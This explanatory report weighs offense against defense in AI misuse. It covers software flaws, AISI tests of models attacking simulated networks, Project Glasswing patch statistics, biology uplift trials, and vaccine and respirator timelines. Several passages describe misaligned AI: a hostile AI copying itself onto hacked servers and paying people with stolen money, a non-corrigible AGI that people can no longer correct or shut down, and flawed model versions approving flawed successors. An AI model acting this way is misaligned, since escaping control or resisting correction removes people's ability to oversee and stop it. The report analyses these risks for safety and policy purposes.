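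This is one form of societal adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper argues that adaptation becomes more important as the number of AI developers grows, because it gets harder to control what all of them build and release.

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for longer, which raises G. Researchers can also forecast capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a bioweapon. If people get a warning F months before the capability exists, and act on it, the exposure window is

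W = D + P − G − F

In the second row of the table, a warning of 7.5 months would be enough to close the window, but only if it were specific enough for manufacturers to know what to make. A warning that "AI may soon help with biology" would be too vague.

Toner thought that one buffer had already begun. OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and she thought this forecast was clear enough to justify preparing. More than a year has passed, so that buffer may be nearly over. The need for laboratory skills and materials may hold attackers back for longer.

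Some people think the best models can always protect against weaker ones, for instance by designing vaccines against viruses that attackers made with last year's model. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. In the timing model, having the better model makes D small but doesn't change P, so the vaccine could still come too late.

She acknowledges that her strategy could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several new threats might also arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, and she does not "particularly like our chances" if that happens. She limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to new tools in the wrong hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

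### How much each side has to spend

Defenders who start in time can still lose if protection costs far more than attack. The usual measure is the offense-defense balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for wars over territory as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1 and favors the defender.

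Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a great deal can change when both sides double their spending, although a single ratio suggests that nothing does. A wall along half a border does little good because the enemy can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful for twice the cost. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications before the Second World War, did not extend along the border with Belgium, and Germany's plan took advantage of the gap. Cost seems to have been one reason for the gap, so France might have fared better if both countries had spent twice as much.

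Their model of software has the same pattern. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds a of them and the defender finds d, each at random and independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

a × (1 − d/N)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 of them at random. The attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Improving both sides' tools therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

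The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough money, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find a point with too little protection.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough of them to block every missile. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile. If 10 missiles meet 10 interceptors, 2 get through on average, and if 100 meet 100, 20 do. In this case, more spending on both sides always helps the attacker. Drone swarms might be better for defenders, since drones can hover close together and each can deal with several attackers, but Garfinkel and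 Dafoe call this far from certain.

They leave attacks with pathogens to later work. Clean air in every building and masks for everyone might satisfy all four conditions in principle. In practice the second would be extremely expensive, and a contagious pathogen needs only a few unprotected places to start spreading. The attacker's cost also doesn't rise with the number of victims, because the pathogen copies itself.

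Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools for finding software flaws to favor defenders in the long run, provided defenders find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The short-run effect is unclear, because more searching helps attackers at first, but different tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

Their model leaves out new flaws and the time it takes to install fixes. It counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If the defender finds every flaw but 30% of computers don't have the fixes installed, attackers can still break into those computers. The defender's long-run advantage therefore depends on quick installation as well as thorough searching.

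Organizations can also be at different points on the same curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to "trailing-edge" organizations, whose security lags far behind the best. Better tools may favor a large technology company that already searches its code very thoroughly, but mainly help the attackers at a small hospital with little money for security.

In rough notes titled *Offense defense balance*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) separates weak points that defenders can fix from those they can only watch. A fixed bug stays fixed, so if both sides get better at finding bugs, the bugs run out and the defender gains. But a guard can watch only so many places at once, so if both sides find more ways in, the attacker gains. Cunningham also suggests that fast technological change favors offense. He doesn't give a reason, but an obvious one is that defenders never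 finish fixing weak points if each new product adds more.

Each of these results concerns a single kind of attack. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay from the newsletter The Course Correct, argues that no technology has a single offense-defense balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, what they want and where. Its author imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor. A second neighbor has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen but has never dared to use it for fear that it would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. The example is contrived, but vaccines raise a similar worry, since a government that had vaccinated its own people would have less reason to fear its own pathogen.

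### Trust, law and a single lost battle

A well-behaved AI might fail to stop a dangerous one even if both were equally intelligent. Steve Byrnes (2022) makes this argument in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. He expects this failure in many scenarios because attack can be easier than defense, well-behaved AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

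That leaves Byrnes with drastic options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could build a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, meaning they could no longer correct it or shut it down, and let it defend them as it saw fit. Or they could build a huge defense after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe, if they survived it. Byrnes considers all three unlikely. The second option would avoid the delays of waiting for people to trust the AI and give it permission, but it would do so by taking the decision away from them, so a mistake in the AI's goals could be permanent.

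*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) looks more closely at what a defending AI would be allowed to do. An AI that follows its owners' intentions would have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable for what it did. A hostile AI could copy itself onto any server it could hack and pay people with stolen money. The paper compares the defending AI to existing organizations. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few legal options beyond them. The police can act only on their own territory and only after someone has broken the law. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war.

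If an AI gained control entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it. Its owner might not object either, since some people may want their AI to run the world. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could themselves threaten people or make their lives worse.

They acknowledge that obeying the law also has advantages. A lawful defender can work openly with the authorities and may have more money, staff and public credibility. The law is also less of an obstacle than their account of the police implies. Breaking into a computer and conspiring to make a biological weapon are already crimes, so a hostile AI would probably break the law long before it was close to taking over. National borders look like the more serious limit, because an attack can start in a country that refuses to help.

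Barten and Martin also propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one field and winning there is enough to take over. The theorem is true by definition, so it matters only if such a field exists. They think an extremely deadly bioweapon might qualify.

Several layers of defense can be less reassuring than they seem, because safeguards multiply protection only when the same attack must get past all of them. If an attacker must get past three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the attack succeeds once in a thousand tries. But if there are attacks in five fields and success in any one is enough, independent defenses that each hold 99% of the time will still fail in at least one field 4.9% of the time.

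Barten and Martin estimate that the current balance strongly favors offense in biology and moderately favors it in cybersecurity, though they describe their estimates as speculative. They find the balance in other fields unclear or dependent on the situation. Seth Herd, commenting on their post, thinks defenses of this kind might hold against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to provide months or years of extra safety, which might be crucial if people use the time well.

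### The case that the balance rarely shifts

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and progress, thinks that people who worry about the balance between attack and defense are ignoring history. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet attackers and defenders are still roughly matched. Reading a human genome costs about a millionth of what it once did, but there has been no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied a lot since 1400 but has no clear long-run trend, even though armies have gone from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

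Tabarrok explains this stability in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* (2024). He compares predictions of disaster to the fear that oil would run out, which overlooked how high prices would lead people to substitutes and new sources. Defenders similarly adapt when attack becomes cheaper. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any defense that worked and cost less than losing its carriers. Owners of more valuable targets can afford to spend more on defending them.

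Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance. A strong defense can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest a long-run advantage for offense. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, and O'Keefe is almost certain that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%.

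He also argues that a brief advantage can be enough. Many societies have conquered or wiped out others, and the balance recovered too late to help the losers. States have a reason to develop defenses against their own weapons, because their rivals will copy those weapons. An AI that no longer depended on human labor might not need such defenses. If it poisoned the atmosphere, for example, it would have little to fear from the same weapon.

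O'Keefe adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. Judging by eye from the graph of war deaths that Tabarrok used, he finds no war before 1600 that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people in the world, and several in each century since. According to a commenter, this trend may come more from the size of alliances than from the power of weapons. Wars used to be local, so even the English Civil War, which killed about 4.5% of the population, hardly affected the world total, while modern wars involve many more countries at once. O'Keefe concedes that the worst wars have killed barely 1% of humanity, so the record gives little reason to expect one that kills everyone.

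That record is good evidence that people adapt to gradual changes they can survive, but much weaker evidence about sudden changes. A reply to Tabarrok's theory argues that rivals stay in balance when the advantage shifts slowly compared with the time they need to adapt, but that a large, fast shift can let one side win outright. In the timing model, the time needed to adapt is D + P, and faster research may shorten G much more than P.

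One of Tabarrok's own examples is the protection of American presidents. Accurate long-range rifles made assassination easier, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. But accurate rifles had been common for about a century when a gunman with a rifle killed President Kennedy in an open car in 1963. Presidents stopped riding in open cars, and their limousines got permanent armored roofs, only after his death.

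## What software security and biology show

Software security and biology provide some real values for the time to design a defense, the deployment lag and the diffusion lag in the timing model. In 2026, AI systems began finding thousands of software flaws, and their developers tried to give defenders a head start. AI has had less effect on biology so far, but the covid-19 pandemic left a good record of how long it takes to protect people from a new pathogen.

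### What AI can do to a computer network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated networks for models to attack. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

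AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead over its main competitor was short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

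AISI tracks AI cyber capability by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether this is a new, faster trend or a single jump. Its tests are also becoming too easy, since only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

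These simulations are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but can't tell whether the model would succeed against good defenses. Many real systems are weakly defended, and AI agents have since broken into some during tests that went wrong, which the next section discusses.

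### The defenders' head start

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on April 7 without releasing it to the public. It gave the model first to defenders through Project Glasswing, a program whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. The defenders could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. In June, the company added about 150 organizations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, to the original 50 or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

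ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialized for security, to security professionals in a limited preview. By August both companies required organizations to register before using the models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in about a month that they rated as high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, about 400 of them serious.

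Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, and most of the details are still secret because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Some outside evidence suggests that defenders did become more productive. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that notable organizations published in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Defenders were also using other models, so the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from Mythos.

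### More flaws than people can fix

Finding flaws was only the first step. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard showing what happened to the flaws its models found in such software.

| Stage | Number by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
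| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released patch, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed 12% of those they received. Project Glasswing had been running for about seven months by then, so the maintainers had fixed roughly three flaws a day. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take four years.

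The real delay may be shorter. Many of the reports were recent, some were false alarms, and a maintainer may sensibly leave a harmless flaw alone. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, it gave these unannounced fixes as one reason for the low number. It also said that most maintainers were still within the 90 days it normally allowed, and acknowledged that they had too much work. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Half a year later, the first 90-day periods had long since ended but the share of fixed flaws was still low, so overwork now looks like the main explanation.

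*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. The company counted just 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. It is unclear why this is so far below the dashboard's 629. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained 15 fixes while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

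The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also complained about false alarms. Their reports came from a free scanner that Anthropic offers to open-source projects, which sends findings without human review. Of 34 reports on curl, the maintainers judged that 19 described no security flaw and 6 described minor ones, while 9 were still waiting for review. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The two figures come from different processes, and one program is a small sample, but false alarms take up maintainers' time whoever sends them.

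Projects fix flaws much faster when the people who find them own the code. Mozilla could repair Firefox without asking anyone, and companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks of its launch. AI can also write many of the patches, and some Glasswing partners use it to check code before release. Open-source projects are trying to get more people and better organization. In June 2026, around 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

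In the public catalog of software flaws, VulnCheck also identified 442 that Anthropic had helped to find, and attackers had used only two of them. This suggests that most of the flaws are less useful to criminals than the word "critical" implies. But a flaw usually enters the catalog when the software's maintainers are ready to fix it, so the count largely leaves out the unfixed flaws that would be most useful to an attacker. Attacks might also be rare because defenders found the flaws first.

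### From a patch to a protected computer

Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. This average presumably covers only flaws that had already been fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Owners of the affected systems then have to install the patch.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed how much damage a software flaw can cause even after a patch exists. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, but the owners of the affected computers had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. The attack spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England.

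More recent figures are not much better. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that, during the year, organizations completely fixed only 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls and other devices that connect them to the internet. The median time was 32 days. Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. A patch can itself speed up the attack, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. These measurements predate Mythos Preview, so defenders were already behind before AI became good at this work.

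### Whether the head start was long enough

The diffusion lag in software depends largely on when attackers can download a model and run it without supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag from tests of two open-weight models in 2026. The better one, GLM-5.2, was released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed like the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and like a closed model from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, a US government testing center, found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before.

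If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, open models that lag by 4 to 7 months can handle tasks between a third and a bit over half as long as closed models can. That difference matters, but attackers can partly make up for it by making many cheap attempts. One long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

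AISI warned that its estimate might not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Partial evidence came on August 14, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, and then let anyone download it. A high score on known flaws doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 could take over a network as often as Mythos Preview. But if the two are roughly comparable, defenders had less than five months after the launch of Project Glasswing before anyone could have a similar tool. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months.

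The five-month head start was enough for software like Firefox. Mozilla fixed the flaws it found within weeks, and most copies of the browser update themselves. If finding, fixing and installing take two months and attackers need five, users are protected three months before attackers can exploit those flaws. The head start was too short for much open-source software, because maintainers had still not fixed most of the reported flaws by November, more than two months after the release of GLM-5.3, and many organizations will install the eventual patches late or never. Still, even a few months let some of the most widely used products fix their flaws first, so *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went too far when it argued in June that progress in open models was making restrictions on Mythos pointless.

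A recent change to Anthropic's rules shows how quickly the advantage is shrinking. When Anthropic reports a flaw, it normally keeps the details secret until a deadline, so that maintainers can write a patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic now sees more and more cases in which somebody does. Google's security team, Project Zero, plans a slower change, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

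Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each month of discovering a secret flaw by themselves. Over three months, the risk from keeping it secret is about 3%. If the monthly chance is 30%, the risk is 66%, because

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

In the second case, secrecy gives users little protection after the first month, and a deadline may help by forcing a faster patch. But publishing the flaw raises the chance that attackers know about it to 100%, so an early deadline harms users if the maintainers can't meet it. Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

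Rediscovery also helps defenders, because it makes each fix more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Duplicates are still under 5% of all findings, so many flaws probably remain, but the increase is weak evidence for the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe expected, in which more searching eventually favors the defender.

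### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

In biology, the corresponding question is how much AI helps an untrained person make a pathogen. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus.

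The main measure was whether people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. A standard calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate.

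Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Overall, AI models from mid-2025 do not seem to have turned novices into competent virologists, but they may have made them somewhat better.

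The models are now more than a year old, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models. AI already makes a large difference to biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI answered difficult biology problems correctly about four times as often as novices with only the internet. The contrast between the two studies suggests that practical skill is still an obstacle, at least for beginners. Neither study is strong evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill and may mainly need help with planning or with an unfamiliar technique.

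Nobody has measured a diffusion lag for biology like AISI's 4 to 7 months, or knows how many years the need for equipment, materials and practice adds. The lag could also be very uneven. With the same AI model, a novice might need several years and a well-equipped team one.

### A danger that nobody has built

Mirror bacteria are a rare example of a danger that scientists identified long before anyone could create it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms from all known life. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some researchers had hoped to build a complete mirror cell.

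In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists concluded that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread through many ecosystems without anyone being able to stop it. Some of them had worked toward making mirror cells before they studied the risks.

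They judged that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take major investment. They recommended that nobody build one and that funders not support attempts to do so, but said research on individual mirror molecules could continue. In the timing model, this gives at least ten years of warning before the capability exists, far more than software defenders have had.

Even so, the warning doesn't provide a defense. An antibiotic or a resistant crop might protect some people and some food, but probably not whole ecosystems. The only protection is not to build the organism, which depends on restraint and on how many people could build one. At present that number may be zero. AI that speeds up biology could shorten the decade and eventually reduce the skill required, so the agreement would have to cover more and more people. A malicious reader could also learn from the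 warning what to aim for. The researchers who issued it accepted that risk because others might otherwise have kept working toward the same goal with good intentions.

### How long a vaccine takes

The covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna, working with the US National Institutes of Health, settled on a vaccine design two days later and gave the first volunteer an injection on March 16. The large trial of whether the vaccine worked began on July 27 and had its first result on November 16. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18.

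Getting from the sequence to authorization took 342 days, and designing the vaccine took two of them. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The large trial could not finish until enough volunteers had caught covid-19 in their ordinary lives. Its first analysis used 95 cases, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccinated group, which implies that the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases.

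The two-day figure also makes the design look easier than it was, because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target and how to stabilize it. By contrast, there is still no effective HIV vaccine, more than four decades after the American health secretary said in 1984 that he hoped to have one ready for testing within about two years. A superintelligence might solve such problems, but until it did, vaccine design would be the slow step for some pathogens.

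After the vaccines were authorized, they still had to reach people. By the end of 2021, about half the world's population had received the standard two doses, but in low-income countries fewer than one person in ten had received even one. For the world as a whole, the deployment lag was therefore closer to two years than one.

Governments and drug companies have since adopted the 100 Days Mission, which the Group of Seven endorsed in 2021. The goal is to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organization that funds vaccines, wants to do much of the work in advance by preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, keeping networks of trial sites ready, and reserving factories. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated in a modeling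 study that a covid-19 vaccine on that schedule could have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

Even 100 days is a long time when a pathogen spreads fast. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in that time. A hundred days after the covid-19 sequence was published, there were more than two million confirmed cases. The schedule is also more realistic for a virus that resembles a known one than for a pathogen that an attacker has designed to be unfamiliar. Vaccines can save millions of lives in a pandemic, but people need other protection in its first months.

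### Protection against unknown pathogens

Masks and air cleaning work against pathogens that nobody has identified, so people can prepare them before an outbreak instead of waiting to design and test a countermeasure.

Clean air protects people without requiring them to change their behavior. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of a virus is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation, filters or lamps remove it. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and new equipment adds the equivalent of ten more replacements, the concentration falls to about a sixth of its earlier level. One promising technique is far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates human skin and so could be used while people are in the room. In laboratory tests it removes microbes from the air very quickly. Researchers are still studying its long-term safety and the small amounts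 of ozone it produces.

Results in real buildings are weaker. In a randomized trial published in 2025, researchers installed ultraviolet lamps in Australian homes for older people. Their main measure showed no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections, though another analysis suggested about 12% fewer. The lamps treated shared areas, and residents could still infect one another elsewhere. Similarly, lamps in American schools in the early 1940s seemed to reduce measles greatly, but later trials had poor results where children also mixed on buses and in other crowded places.

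Protective equipment is better understood. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitting half-mask respirator reduces the amount of contaminated air a worker breathes to a tenth. Reusable rubber ones last for years and store well. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others, and that 40% of this happens at home, where nobody wears a mask. If respirators cut the rest to a tenth, the average number of new infections per case is

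3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.38

The outbreak slows a great deal but still grows, because the figure is above 1. Combining respirators with cleaner air at home, or isolating sick people quickly, could bring it below 1. This suggests that several imperfect measures could stop a pathogen if enough people had them.

In March 2020 American officials estimated that a year of severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95 respirators. The national stockpile held about 1% of that, and factories needed many months to expand. Preparing before the emergency would have required money and a decision to spend it, but no new science.

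Early detection gives the other defenses more time. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample, which can reveal a virus that no doctor has thought to test for. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak at a thousandth of the size it would otherwise have reached gains about ten doublings, or 30 days. Early detection would matter most for a pathogen that spreads silently for months before it makes people ill. Several countries run such programs at airports and sewage works, but coverage is limited, and cheaper sequencing alone won't give officials the confidence to act on an ambiguous signal.

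### Copying a fix and making one

| | Software flaw | New pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Time to design a defense | Two weeks on average for early patches; many flaws still open after months | Two days for Moderna's covid-19 vaccine, after years of related research; over 40 years without success for HIV |
| Deployment lag | Minutes to copy a patch; often a month or more to install it, and sometimes never | 11 months to authorize that vaccine; another year to give half the world two doses |
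| Diffusion lag | 4 to 7 months for open-weight models | Unknown; mid-2025 AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory |
| What would shorten the exposure | More maintainers, automatic updates, replacing old machines | Clean air, stockpiled respirators, early detection, reserved factories |

Once a programmer has written a patch, making more copies costs almost nothing. The delay comes from checking and installing it. A company can remove much of that delay by setting up automatic updates in advance, and faster AI can help with the checking.

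Biological defenses can't be copied like software. Every dose of vaccine needs ingredients, a vial, someone to inject it and often refrigeration, and every respirator has to be made in a factory. Biology still appears to have the longer diffusion lag, which may be its main protection at present. If AI shortens that lag before countries have bought respirators and cleaned their indoor air, a better vaccine design will not save the people who fall ill in the first 100 days of an outbreak.

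## Keeping the protecting AI safe as it is improved

Developers have to keep improving a protecting AI, because open-weight models would soon give attackers tools as good as its current ones. Each new version may behave differently from the last. A version that stopped doing what people intend would be dangerous, because it would know the unfixed flaws in their software and have their permission to act quickly in an emergency. The optimist's premise P3 therefore holds only if every version stays aligned.

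### A chain of versions

Suppose that the protecting AI goes through ten generations, and that each has a 2% chance of an alignment failure that nobody corrects in time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten generations succeed is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

If the chance of failure halves with each generation, all ten generations succeed about 96% of the time. The chance of failure could instead rise, since more capable systems may be harder to align.

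| Chance of an uncorrected failure | All 10 generations succeed | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every generation | 82% | 36% |
| Starts at 2% and halves each time | 96% | 96% |
| Starts at 2% and grows by a fifth each time | 58% | 0% |

The chain can last forever only if the chances of failure add up to a finite total, the same condition the hazard rate has to meet. If the chance of failure halves each time, the total never exceeds 4%.

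Each new version of the protecting AI could turn out to be unsafe, so improving it more slowly lowers the total risk only if developers use the extra time to check each version more carefully. Fewer, larger improvements wouldn't necessarily help, because each version would be further beyond the abilities of the people and AI systems checking it.

Nobody knows the real chance of failure, and the 2% is only an illustration. Suppose it comes from 10% of new versions having a serious flaw and the checks missing 20% of those flaws. If the checks missed half of them, the chance of failure would be 5% per generation, and all ten generations would succeed only 60% of the time. If the checks missed just 5%, all ten would succeed 95% of the time.

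As the protecting AI is improved, the risk falls only if checking improves faster than flaws become harder to detect. An optimist expects the risk to fall because each version can help check the next, and a more capable version is a better checker. But the next version is also more capable, so its flaws may be harder to find.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If an early version has a hidden flaw and people use it to check its successor, it may approve a successor with the same flaw. Two checkers that each miss 20% of flaws will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones. A common cause of failure can also help. If there is a 2% chance that the whole approach to alignment is wrong, and otherwise it works for every version, the chain succeeds 98% of the time, however long it is.

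### Two feedback loops

*AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them build the next. In the safety loop, people use AI that is already safe to improve their methods of alignment, their estimates of danger and their ability to hold back AI development. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI for the same work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

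For example, suppose developers can make AI safe up to a capability of 120 on some scale, and the best AI is at 100. With AI help, capability rises by 10 points a month. If human researchers working alone raise the safe limit by 2 points a month, capability passes the limit after two and a half months. If AI speeds up the safety work so that the limit also rises by 10 points a month, capability never passes the limit. If developers instead hold capability growth to 5 points a month while humans still do the safety work alone, capability passes the limit after almost seven months.

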